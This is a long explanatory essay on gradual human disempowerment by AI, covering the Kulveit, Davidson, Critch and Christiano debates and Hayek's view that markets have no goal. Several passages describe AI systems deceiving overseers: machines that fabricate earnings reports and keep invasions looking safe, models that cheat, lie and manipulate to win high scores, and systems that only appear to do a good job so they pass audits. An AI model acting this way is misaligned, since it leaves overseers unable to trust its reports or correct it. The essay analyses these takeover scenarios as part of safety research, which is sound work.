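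This fits the theory, but there are exceptions. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still the democracy it was when it found the oil, so the effect of the money may depend on the institutions that receive it. That would be good news for countries that are democracies when AI revenue arrives. But every oil state still needs people to serve as soldiers, police and officials. AI might replace them too, and then the danger would be greater than it has been in rentier states.

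The paper also cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed taxes and soldiers. It attributes mass schooling partly to the same need. But one of its sources on schools, Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?*, refers to the "violent origins" of public school systems. A state that needs people may teach them to obey, which isn't the same as serving them. The paper gives South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that had to educate their people and became democracies about two generations later. A possible counterexample is the Soviet Union, which educated its people but remained a dictatorship for about seventy years.

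Kulveit has also used the British monarchy as an example. Officials have collected customs duties in the king's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say in setting the duties and could spend the money, but today the monarch has almost no say. A commenter on Davidson's review objected that kings lost this power through force and the threat of it, rather than gradually. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, and French revolutionaries showed other kings what could happen to them by beheading Louis XVI. The comment makes the monarchy look more like a warning about violent takeovers. Still, someone can keep a title, a palace and formal authority over taxes for centuries after losing control of them.

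These examples make it plausible that governments pay more attention to people they need, but they don't test the idea. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that the benefit of being needed is hard to see because nobody has ever seen it absent. A leading machine-learning conference published a version of the argument as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, and a position paper need not report an experiment. The examples also don't show how much attention governments would still pay to people they no longer needed, especially where those people had long been used to voting and owning property.

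### People would still own capital

Davidson's main objection is that people could lose their wages without losing economic power, because by default people own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, competition among endless copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever remained. He expects a few people to become extremely powerful and considers that a serious risk, but he doesn't expect everyone to lose power.

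An example with invented figures shows how far these outcomes differ. Suppose wages make up 60% of all income, and profits, rent and interest make up the other 40%. The richest tenth of people earn a fifth of the wages and own four-fifths of the capital, so they receive 44% of all income and the other nine-tenths receive 56%. If AI then eliminated wages and ownership didn't change, people as a whole would still receive all the income, but the share going to the other nine-tenths would fall to 20%. If the economy also grew tenfold, their average income would more than triple, but anyone who owned nothing would have no income.

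Kulveit and colleagues replied that owning things is less secure than this suggests. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs whose wealth came from new industries. Kulveit added that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. Co-author David Duvenaud pointed out that a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments, a single confiscation could ruin them all.

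Duvenaud also noted in the 2025 discussion that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter replied that such restrictions would hold back AI systems at least as much as people, so the restrictions would help well-connected people more than machines. This seems right, and it supports Davidson's prediction of a small, rich elite.

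The argument about AI wages is less settled. One of the authors objected that by Davidson's reasoning monkeys should have nothing to fear from people, because people would multiply until they could barely feed themselves. Davidson replied that nobody runs the human economy to supply monkeys, whereas people who held the spending money would still direct an AI economy. His critic answered that corporations also face competition, yet sometimes earn a profit, reinvest it and gain a lasting advantage. The disagreement depends partly on how fiercely AI systems would compete, and no one in the exchange had an estimate.

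### People would still vote

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper proposing that AI agents act through human-owned "A-corps", answers fears of disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, includes a story in which people lose most of that power. Robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030 and promise to give their earnings to charity. They become the main producers and consumers, and eventually most of the electorate. Some legislature would have to give robots the vote while people were still the majority, and because voters have an obvious reason to refuse, someone would have to persuade them.

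Kulveit thinks persuasion is a danger because culture shapes what people want. He says people in India and Pakistan with almost no money run anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate in America and even the views of people millions of times richer. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. Duvenaud answered that people already run clickbait businesses, and companies competing for attention might tell their AI systems to do the same, so human ownership doesn't help if the owners profit from misleading everyone else.

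Votes may also give people less control now than the objection assumes. David Manheim, in a comment on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), pointed out that a majority of citizens who want a company to turn off a data centre can't reliably make it do so, because liberal democracies have procedures that protect the company. He added that wealth was already concentrating power before AI played much part. David Krueger, who co-wrote the original paper, was happy to see gradual disempowerment as continuing an older trend, in which technology for processing information and modelling people helps turn money into influence.

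*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 essay, makes a similar point against the paper. It argues that the paper's framework assumes institutions are aligned enough for people to notice and correct problems, and that remedies based on that assumption may also fail if it is wrong. The paper did say that institutions satisfy people only imperfectly, but the criticism still matters for anyone who plans to rely on elections or regulators, because they need to know how well these work today.

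### Institutions already support people who don't work

A society can support people whose labour it doesn't need, as societies already do with children, disabled people and pensioners. In many countries pensioners live fairly well, and nobody expects them to go back to work in return.

A co-author of the paper replied that old people usually lose influence long before they die, as they leave work and drift away from the places where others make decisions and shape culture. He thinks almost everyone would be in this position. This describes relative disempowerment well, but many retired people live comfortably with it and can still vote.

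A better reason to doubt the comparison is that pensioners and children depend on a majority whom the economy and the state still need. Working people pay for pensions, expect to need them later and often love somebody who is drawing one. Children will grow up to work. If nobody's work were needed, that majority would be gone. Sympathy and law already account for some of the support that people receive, and they might sustain it without such a majority, but again no country has tested how much they could achieve alone.

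### Whose interests would the AI systems serve?

Davidson also thinks that properly aligned AI systems would warn people who were about to lose control. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would have every reason to listen, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved are about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI. And because this loss of power would be gradual, he sees less need to work on it in advance.

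Kulveit replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. An AI system that does what its developer wants may still help to take power away from most people, if the developer is a company or a government department serving its own interests. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, human leaders might end up approving decisions they had no real part in. If the systems instead serve the president personally, the country is on its way to dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals. Kulveit answered that people at the top of large organisations have less freedom than outsiders imagine, and often serve the organisation more than they direct it.

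Krueger doubted that leaders would cooperate even with good advice. Some might accept a bargain that keeps them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets their AI systems do whatever the systems want. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others, since those who refuse may not keep enough power to matter later. He also expected safe AI to perform worse, by enough to tempt competitors to do without it even if researchers know how to build it.

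Waiting is also risky, because governments may lose their reason to act. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing the use of AI early, before states come to depend on AI revenue and lose interest in their citizens. But Critch's competitive pressure applies to the tax as well. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a restriction costs, the harder firms will try to get around it, and that countries which refuse restrictions may become the richest. They think such limits would mostly buy time, and say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

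Davidson tried to write the strongest version of the argument himself. In it, companies sell AI systems that flatter users, because users prefer them, and stop offering systems that tell unwelcome truths. Governments also like to hear that their policies are wise. Nobody forbids honest AI, but few people use it, and those who do can't persuade the rest. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still less worrying than AI that seeks power. He thought companies would want honest answers for their own use, and that AI systems that had to be truthful where people could check their answers might be truthful elsewhere too.

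## The case for aligning individual AI systems first

In Critch's production web scenario, automated firms use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need, including the people who own the firms. If each firm's AI systems were trying to do what the owners wanted, it is hard to see why they would let the owners die.

Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, raised this objection in 2021 comments on Critch's essay. They suspected that a story like his can end in ruin only if some of its AI systems are misaligned in the ordinary sense. If they are right, the first job is to make individual AI systems serve the people they work for.

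### Looking for the misaligned machine

Kosoy thought the management software and deal-making programs in Critch's stories weren't aligned with their own users, so she didn't think the stories showed a need for a new kind of alignment research.

Christiano went through Critch's production web asking what an aligned system would do at each point. Competition might force an aligned firm to automate, trade with other automated firms and reinvest nearly everything it earned. But competition doesn't determine where the wealth finally goes, because the firm's owners can ask for some of it and get it. Christiano asked when and why the firms would stop paying their owners, and why an AI chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board. If oxygen were running short, he would expect aligned systems to work as hard to secure it as Critch's machines work to secure electricity.

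Aligning individual AI systems first does not require competition to end. In the interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he typically imagines groups of people still competing for money and military power, with AI systems doing more and more of the work for them.

Christiano has also written his own disaster story, in which every machine looks for plans that people will approve of afterwards. A factory's software fabricates its earnings reports. Later, a defence system lets invaders take a city as long as they help keep it looking safe. A whole economy of machines takes part, but Christiano says that each one is misaligned, rather than trying to help people and failing because of what the others did. So a disaster can involve thousands of systems and still come from a fault that each of them has separately.

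Christiano thinks intent alignment would be enough to prevent the production web, but not to remove every danger. He told Critch that AI progress creates or worsens other threats to human survival. Kosoy also saw some reasons to study AI systems in groups. Systems that serve different people might get stuck in an outcome that all those people dislike. Aligned systems might also have to compete with unaligned ones, in which case safety mustn't make them much less capable. She suspected that nobody could fully meet this requirement and that aligned systems would need a head start.

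Eric Drexler, who has long written about advanced technology, questioned whether firms try to benefit their shareholders even now. Firms try to raise their share price, and they can do this in ways that hurt the people who own the shares. A company might poison the place where a shareholder lives, trap and exploit customers who also own shares, or damage another company that the same people own. Suppose someone has £1,000 of shares in each of two brickmakers, and one becomes 10% more valuable by driving the other out of business. The shareholder gains £100 on the first and loses £1,000 on the second, and so is £900 poorer.

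Share price is a proxy for what shareholders want. Christiano could reply that an AI system trying to do what shareholders want would detect when the proxy failed them. But the firm, not its shareholders, buys the system and gives it instructions. If the firm tells an obedient system to raise the share price, shareholders may get more of the results Drexler describes.

### Boards that stop checking

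Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that treating a number close to 1 as if it were 1 is dangerous. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost 0, whereas 1 would stay at 1. If each decision by an AI chief executive preserves 99.99% of what the board cares about, 37% is left after 10,000 decisions and less than 0.01% after 100,000.

This arithmetic works only if the errors accumulate uncorrected. The board would normally correct them, but Critch explained why it might stop. At first his AI executive meets the board regularly, and the board's advice keeps it on course. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The executive warns that its decisions will suit the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they can't reach an agreement, and competition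 law may make one harder to reach. Since the executive has followed its instructions throughout, Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining between the boards.

Christiano thought Critch had described a very ordinary case of misalignment. He said that if alignment research made no progress, you would get a system that keeps you happy with each decision while moving further and further from what you want. He would also call a system misaligned if it took your property and wouldn't give it back, or if it behaved well only when you could check.

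A loyal human manager who sees the board less often will make more mistakes, but won't knowingly do things that will kill its members. If Critch's executive is loyal in this way, its decisions could kill the board only if it fails to see where they are leading or the board knowingly accepts the danger. Either could happen, but the first requires an executive that can run a huge company and yet is surprisingly bad at predicting the results of its decisions.

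One commenter suggested that the two men had different meetings in mind. If a small team can correct the executive in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned. If correcting it takes a large part of the effort spent training it, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects the checks to get harder as AI improves, while Critch expects them to stay easy but become too slow for a company that wants to keep up.

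Another commenter imagined two AI systems that each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. Each chooses its best response to the other, and they end up in a struggle that makes the Earth uninhabitable. This supports Critch's claim that mostly aligned systems can be disastrous together. It also supports Christiano, because the systems are fighting over the 10% that isn't aligned. The commenter added that a system that planned by asking what people would approve of wouldn't choose such a fight.

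### Would faithful systems make a deal?

Even if competition kept any AI executive from slowing down alone, many of them might see the danger and propose an agreement. Kosoy thought systems that were bad at cooperating would have a reason to redesign themselves if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. People could also ask an aligned system to design more cooperative ones. She found it plausible that aligning each system would then be enough to solve the problem of cooperation, though she wanted more research on this.

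In the brick town, the last 20 of the 60 lots are worth £210 to the builders after paying for the bricks, and do £400 of damage to the residents. Suppose AI systems acting for the residents offer the builders £300 to go without those lots. The builders would be £90 better off and the residents £100 better off, so both sides should accept. In a real town, the residents would have to find each other, agree on who pays and trust the builders to keep their word. AI negotiators might make this much easier.

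But the residents would be paying £300 to breathe less smoke, and the other 40 lots would still do £800 of damage. People with no money, or no AI system to represent them, would have little to offer. Christiano's argument works well against the production web because the owners die along with everyone else. It works less well for people who own nothing, because a firm can harm them while serving its shareholders perfectly.

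Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, applied the argument to governments. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of more than $130 trillion worldwide, and the AI industry was even more concentrated. If AI advisers honestly told the leaders of these countries that they were about to die with everyone else, Shulman thought the leaders would have good reason to act. They would be few enough to reach an agreement, and they could make large sacrifices and still stay ahead of smaller countries. He compared this to avoiding nuclear war, which threatens leaders personally, rather than to climate policy. He acknowledged that the situation would be different if AI let tiny countries or firms match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

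Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would race to give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% or less. These were personal guesses, and he said both estimates had fallen over the previous three years as researchers and governments took the dangers more seriously.

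Another commenter described a possible war between countries with loyal but incompetent AI advisers. Leaders trust the advisers on military matters because they are good at other things. The advisers sincerely recommend automatic threats of retaliation, and something triggers them. Shulman replied that AI powerful enough to run a war should also be able to forecast this risk. The commenter was less sure that leaders would avoid relying on AI that couldn't forecast it.

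Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) doesn't rule out such a war, because an aligned adviser can still give terrible advice, and might even build an unaligned system by mistake. The hope that faithful systems will prevent disasters depends on their being good at forecasting and bargaining as well. (Experiments with groups of AI systems give some evidence about this.)

### What it costs to keep human values

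If the AI systems can't reach an agreement, a firm that serves people has to survive against rivals that don't. Christiano thinks serving people would put the firm at a very small disadvantage.

Imagine two firms that start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows 5% a year. The other spends a little on what its owners care about and grows 4.9%. After t years, the second firm's size as a fraction of the first's is

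relative size = (1.049 ÷ 1.05)ᵗ

After a century this ratio is 0.91, so the second firm is about 9% smaller than the first, though it has still grown to about 120 times its original size. With an advantage this small, the kilns without filters would take about 2,300 years instead of 114 to go from a tenth of the industry to half.

Christiano used savings to make the same point. If everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, you spend five times as large a share of your income as they do. He estimated that your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case. He added that taxes typically transfer far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

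Shulman has made a similar argument about space. A civilisation that wants to fill the stars with happy lives could spread almost as fast as one that cares only about spreading, if it waited to create those lives until there was nowhere left to reach. The instructions for creating them later would add almost nothing to the weight of its spacecraft. People on Earth couldn't wait that long for food and air, but Christiano thinks a fast-growing economy could provide these for a small fraction of its wealth.

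The loss could be much larger in other circumstances. If the second firm grew 4% a year, it would be 62% smaller after a century, and at 3% it would be 85% smaller. The formula also assumes that a slightly less competitive firm grows only slightly more slowly, which isn't true of every market. If two kilns sell identical bricks and one has to charge 10p more because of its values, builders who notice may all go to the cheaper kiln, leaving the other with no sales. A small disadvantage can also be decisive in a contest that somebody wins early. If a rival can strike first while an AI system waits an hour for human approval, it hardly matters that the delay would have had little effect on growth over a century.

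Critch worried mainly about this early period. He agreed that supporting people costs little in the long run, but thought that those who ignored human values might gain an important advantage while several AI powers were competing. When Christiano asked where the advantage would come from, Critch described two countries whose cultures both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about power runs its businesses more efficiently. That country pulls ahead, so the other copies the group's methods. The power-seeking groups in both countries then cooperate easily because they share a simple goal, and eventually they overwhelm the cultures they came from.

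This explains how the group's methods could spread once it was ahead, but Christiano still wanted to know how it got ahead. He also asked for an example of the cooperation, and why American widget makers would share their methods with Chinese ones when they could make more money by selling those methods. Critch replied that automated firms could strike deals that benefited both sides, and that the fastest and simplest parts of a company might gradually take it over. He didn't give the example, so it remains unclear why people who only want power would beat people who want other things and are patient enough to invest.

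Christiano does recognise that keeping human values could be a large competitive disadvantage, mainly because researchers may be able to build powerful AI or aligned AI but struggle to build AI that is both. Firms that used misaligned systems would then have a real advantage. He expects research on individual systems to be the easiest way to reduce that advantage. Someone who expects the early winners to take everything has more reason to look for agreements that slow the competition.

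### Does the word still mean anything?

If "misaligned" applies to a smoky brick industry, a feed that makes people angry and a chatbot that deceives its user, calling something misaligned doesn't explain what went wrong. The word could end up meaning only that somebody dislikes the result. Christiano dislikes defining alignment as the problem of building AI that has good effects for similar reasons. That definition makes it trivially true that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe, without showing how to solve it.

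In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano defends a narrow definition of alignment on practical grounds. Working out what people want, or giving an AI system more knowledge about the world, may be useful. But he thinks much of this work is less urgent than getting the system to try to help, and likely to need totally different methods. He still calls a broader definition defensible.

Critch isn't trying to broaden the term "alignment" either. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) had already promoted the research he thought was needed to address the problems in his stories. It includes multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error alongside each other, and social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. He told Kosoy that he wouldn't call any of this alignment research,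 though he didn't mind if she did. He complained that almost everyone worried about human extinction from AI was working on alignment, and almost nobody was working on cooperation.

People who prefer the broad meaning can point out that some researchers used "AI alignment" that way before Christiano adopted his narrower definition in 2017. One of them has proposed saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" wherever the difference matters. A broad word can also be useful without explaining anything. "Misaligned" can describe both the brick market and a deceptive chatbot, just as a doctor can call two patients ill before knowing the causes or whether they need the same treatment.

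### Don't economists already do this?

Economists have long studied pollution and competition, and political scientists study how governments reach agreements. They can propose remedies such as a £20 tax on a batch of bricks without help from AI researchers. Christiano thinks reasonably aligned AI systems would face much the same coordination problems as people. He would therefore generally rather improve cooperation between existing people and institutions than work on multi-agent reinforcement learning. Shulman was also sceptical of that research. He thought aligned AI systems could do it themselves once they were smart enough, and that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI.

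Critch disagreed that the problems were so similar, and thought technical inventions could help people cooperate too. His example was blockchains, which let people make contracts that software carries out automatically, though he didn't claim that blockchains would save the world. He also wanted AI researchers to learn from social scientists who study organisations with very good safety records. What social scientists already know is therefore a reason for the two fields to work together. Economists can explain why a smoke tax works, but they may need help designing one for firms whose software makes thousands of deals in less time than an inspector takes to read one.

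Critch and Christiano also disagreed about where another researcher would do the most good. Critch expected trillion-dollar companies to put plenty of effort into making their AI systems do what they wanted, so he would have a newcomer work on bargaining. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet and that a research field takes time to grow. He also thought companies might be satisfied with systems that only appeared to do a good job, since those would please the board and pass an audit.

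Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, thought that Critch's story required failures of both alignment and coordination, so solving either would make it implausible. He leaned towards alignment for technical researchers, but said it mattered more which problem each person found interesting. Critch agreed with this enthusiastically. If Shah is right, Christiano and Kosoy have shown that aligning individual systems could be enough to prevent the production web, but not that it is the only way.

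### Where Christiano stands in 2026

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. According to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. He also said the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

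He gave his reasons in that year's Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises his view that current training methods produce AI models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even.

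The danger he describes still begins, as it did in 2021, with what individual systems are trying to do, but his remedies now include slowing down, shared safety standards and international coordination. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also sees risks in not using powerful AI when other companies and countries do, the kind of competitive pressure that worries Critch. Critch was still writing about such dangers in 2025, when he and Jacob Tsimerman published their story of robots gaining the vote.

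The faithful AI systems that would warn boards and negotiate agreements don't exist yet, and Christiano says that none of the proposed fixes for current training methods is reliable. People will have to make the agreements themselves until one of those fixes is reliable.

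## The case that a market should have no goal

Critch and Christiano both want powerful systems to serve human goals, and they disagree mainly about where to start. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that a market is useful because it has no goal of its own. People who want different things can all use it without first agreeing on what matters most. If he was right, it is a mistake to ask what a market is aligned to, and giving it a single goal would destroy what makes it useful.

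### What a price carries

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that an economy has to make use of knowledge that no single person has in full. If one person knew what everybody wanted and what resources existed, finding the best use for those resources would be a matter of logic. But millions of people each know a small part of this, and much of what they know concerns a particular place and moment. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat has just come free. Such facts go out of date quickly, and statistics leave them out because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

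That person also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and learns it from prices. In Hayek's example, someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin runs out. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Firms then use less tin or switch to substitutes, which become scarcer too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy. Most of the people who adjust never learn why tin became scarcer, and they don't need to, because they should do the same thing in both cases.

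The brick market works the same way. If a flood at the clay pit raises the cost of each lot of bricks from £40 to £50, the price rises to £50 and sales fall from 60 lots to 50. The ten builders who drop out would have paid between £41 and £50, so the town gives up the ten lots that buyers valued least, worth £455 in all. An official who knew about the flood but not about the builders' plans might cancel ten orders at random. On average, those ten lots would have been worth £705 together. Rationing by price therefore loses £250 less on average than cancelling at random, and nobody has to ask the builders what their bricks are worth to them.

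"Worth" here means what a builder would pay, which depends partly on how much money the builder has. A landowner may offer £90 for bricks to build a garden wall when a poor family can offer only £45 for bricks to mend a chimney, and after the flood the family goes without. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek (1982) accepted that a market doesn't ensure that more important needs are met before less important ones. The people in it have no common ranking of needs, so he thought there was no order in which the market ought to meet them.

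### Orders with and without a purpose

Hayek distinguished organisations from spontaneous orders. People set up an organisation, such as an army or a firm, to serve their own purposes. A spontaneous order, such as language, forms when many people follow rules in responding to their own surroundings and nobody arranges the whole. Iron filings around a magnet form a similar kind of order, and you can predict the general shape of their pattern but not the position of any one filing. Hayek argued that because nobody made a spontaneous order for a purpose, it can't have one, however useful people find it.

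Hayek thought the word "economy" hides this difference. A farm is an economy in the strict sense, because the farmer ranks aims and divides the farm's resources among them. A country contains millions of such economies, each with its own ranking, and the market connects them without combining the rankings into one. Hayek called this network a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb that meant to exchange and also to turn an enemy into a friend. Two people can trade without sharing each other's aims or even knowing them, and they are more likely to benefit if they want different things. A kiln owner may sell bricks without knowing whether they will be used for a chapel or a casino. Hayek acknowledged that people in a market sometimes help with projects they would oppose if they knew about them.

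If a market isn't trying to do anything, it can be neither aligned nor misaligned in the narrow sense. Asking whether it is trying to do the right thing would be a category mistake, just as it would be to ask this of the English language.

Giving the market a goal would turn it into an organisation. Suppose the town council decides that the brick industry exists to provide housing, and lets the kilns sell bricks only for houses. Anyone who wants to build a chapel, or has a use for bricks that the council hasn't thought of, now has to persuade the council. Townspeople who could once ignore each other's aims have to fight over whose come first. The council also no longer finds out what the other buyers would have done with the bricks.

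The category mistake disappears if one uses the broad sense and asks only how well the market's results suit people. Hayek asked a similar question himself, and thought lawmakers should try to improve the chances of anyone picked at random from society. This answers "aligned with whom?", and it is a demanding standard for the brick market, since the person picked might live downwind of the kilns. But he also said nobody could put numbers on these chances, so it is hard to show that a real market meets his standard.

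### Improving the rules

Hayek did not oppose all design. He pointed out that perfectly following a rule can produce only chaos, for example if everyone attacks or flees from every stranger. For a market to benefit people, they must respect rules about such things as property and contracts as well as try to earn more. Many of these rules arose without a designer, but people have learned to improve them, and Hayek thought an order could still be spontaneous if someone had designed all its rules.

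He opposed "interference", by which he meant ordering particular people to act so as to bring about a particular result. He compared it to moving the hands of a clock, and improving the general rules to oiling it. Suppose a new law makes anyone whose smoke harms a neighbour pay for the damage. A lot of bricks then costs £60, and sales fall to 40 lots. The council could get the same result by ordering the kilns to sell exactly 40. But if a building boom makes every builder willing to pay £10 more, sales under the law rise to 50 lots, while sales under the order stay at 40. The order prevents ten sales that would together have been worth £55 more than they cost, including the smoke damage.

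Somebody has to pass the law first, though. Without it, the residents' knowledge of how much the smoke makes them cough has no effect on the price of bricks, even though this is the kind of local knowledge Hayek valued. He recognised the problem, writing that owners will balance costs and benefits properly only if they bear the effects of what they do, and he gave air and water pollution as cases where they don't. He was willing to have governments deal with such effects, pay for services that markets can't supply, and guarantee a minimum income to people who can't earn a living. He considered these methods inferior to a working market but necessary where a market couldn't work.

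A market can therefore lack a purpose and still keep returning to a bad result, as the brick market does with 60 lots. Hayek accepted calling an order "purposive" as shorthand, provided this meant only that its members' actions tend to restore it. That is close to calling it an outcome-directed process, so his argument gives no reason to stop asking what outcome a market tends toward.

According to *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, a history of the idea, the earlier economist Carl Menger thought that a law's value depended on its usefulness, and that legislation had often improved on laws that nobody designed. He did not assume, as some admirers of spontaneous orders do, that an institution must be useful if it has survived. Hayek was also modest about prices in 1945, when he wrote that people had stumbled on the price system without understanding it and were still far from making the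 best use of it.

### Could planners do the same work?

Hayek's essay was part of the socialist calculation debate, over whether a state could plan an economy rationally without real markets. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that it couldn't. He reasoned that if the state owned all the machines and materials, nobody would trade them, so they would have no prices, and planners couldn't work out the cheapest way to build a house or a railway.

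Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, describe the best-known reply, by the economist Oskar Lange. Lange proposed that a planning board set prices and tell managers to keep costs as low as possible at those prices. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over until supply matched demand. After the flood, it would notice a shortage of bricks at £40 and raise the price until it reached £50. In 1967 Lange added that computers could now solve the equations directly, and he called the market a "computing device of the pre-electronic age". Cottrell and Cockshott also favour planning and claim that by 1993 computers were fast enough to plan an economy with costs measured in hours of labour.

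The usual Hayekian answer is that planners would lack the data to compute with. Don Lavoie, an economist who defended Mises and Hayek, said the problem was that nobody could write down the equations, not that there were too many to solve. For example, nobody knows the lowest cost of firing a brick until a kiln owner who is afraid of losing customers tries something new. Hayek compared competition to scientific experiments, which would be pointless if people could predict the results. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) likewise reads him as describing a limit on what any single mind can know, not just the inefficiency of planning. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which supports planning, treats the computing problem as solved but calls the argument that planners wouldn't know what to compute "still very valid".

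Cottrell and Cockshott reply that a socialist economy could run experiments too. It could set aside part of its labour as an "innovation budget", and people with new ideas would apply for a share. Two or more agencies would allocate the budget, so an inventor rejected by one could try another. This is a good answer to the claim that only capitalists can experiment. It is less helpful to the shipper with the half-empty steamer, who has to find cargo before the ship leaves and can't wait for an agency to consider an application.

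A mathematical result also supports Hayek up to a point. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) compares people who can send messages back and forth with people who each send a single message to a central planner. In some situations, the first group needs exponentially less information to divide up goods efficiently. At that rate, a problem that takes 20 units of information with back-and-forth messages might take about a million with single messages. But Lange's board also goes back and forth with its managers, so the result counts against a planner who asks only once, not against Lange's scheme.

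Experiments haven't settled the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares several planning methods as algorithms, but acknowledges that its experiment doesn't yet test them on a common discovery task. Hayek thought discovery was the most important part of the problem.

### Does the argument cover a platform?

Hayek, who wrote before social media existed, considered a firm an organisation within the larger spontaneous order of the market, so a firm can have a purpose even though the market can't. When Twitter's engineers gave a reply many times the weight of a retweet in the ranking formula, they wrote part of the company's purpose into it. People designed that formula, so one can ask whom it serves without making a category mistake.

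The network of users, creators and advertisers looks more like a spontaneous order. A knitting club and a political party can use the same site without agreeing on anything. Hayek allowed the rules of such an order to be designed, so it can still qualify even though the company wrote its rules. But he wanted the rules to serve no particular purpose and to leave the details to the people who follow them, as a law against selling faulty bricks leaves builders to find their own bricks. A ranking formula serves the company's purpose, and it settles many details by determining where each post appears in each user's feed.

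A reply to a post is a much worse signal than a price. A defender of the platforms might say that ranking scores do the same job as prices, because the software infers from people's behaviour what millions of them want to read, which no editor could know. That is partly right, but the reason for a reply matters, whereas firms that use tin can ignore the reason for a price rise because it makes no difference to what they should do. One reader replies because a post was helpful and another because it was false, and a formula that gives every reply the same weight will promote both posts equally. Buyers also have to give up money they could have spent on something else, while a reply takes only a few seconds.

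Hayek would probably have let the company choose its own formula as long as rivals were free to offer a better one. He accepted monopolies that lasted by serving customers better than anyone else could, but objected to those that lasted by keeping rivals out. A large platform may fit neither description. Even if the company does nothing to obstruct its rivals, users who dislike its feed may stay because their friends use it. Their staying then reveals little about whether they want the feed, so competition no longer shows what people want.

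Social media platforms, like theatres and department stores, are private places that invite the public in. Hayek thought the law could set uniform safety and health requirements for theatres and stores and leave the owners to add their own terms. Someone who agreed with him could therefore accept general rules about how all platforms rank posts but oppose a regulator who decided which posts people should see.

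## When a group counts as an agent

Most tests of agency are based on how a thing behaves, or how it would behave if its circumstances changed, rather than on where it came from. Hayek denied that a market could have a purpose because nobody had made it for one, but nobody made mice for a purpose either, and they still want food.

### The intentional stance

You could predict a chess computer's next move by studying the physics of its circuits or reading its program, but it's much quicker to assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. He thought that if the stance reliably predicts what something does, there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs and desires.

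People often take this stance towards groups. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of saying that one country wants something that conflicts with another country's interests. Such statements are only approximately true, but they can help people predict what the countries will do.

The stance can also seem to work where it adds nothing. Dennett imagined someone saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone expected that anyway. Saying that the brick market wants to sell 60 lots also adds nothing if supply and demand already predict 60. So if usefulness is the standard for agency, as it is for Korinek and Balwit, describing something as an agent should have to be more useful than the description we already had.

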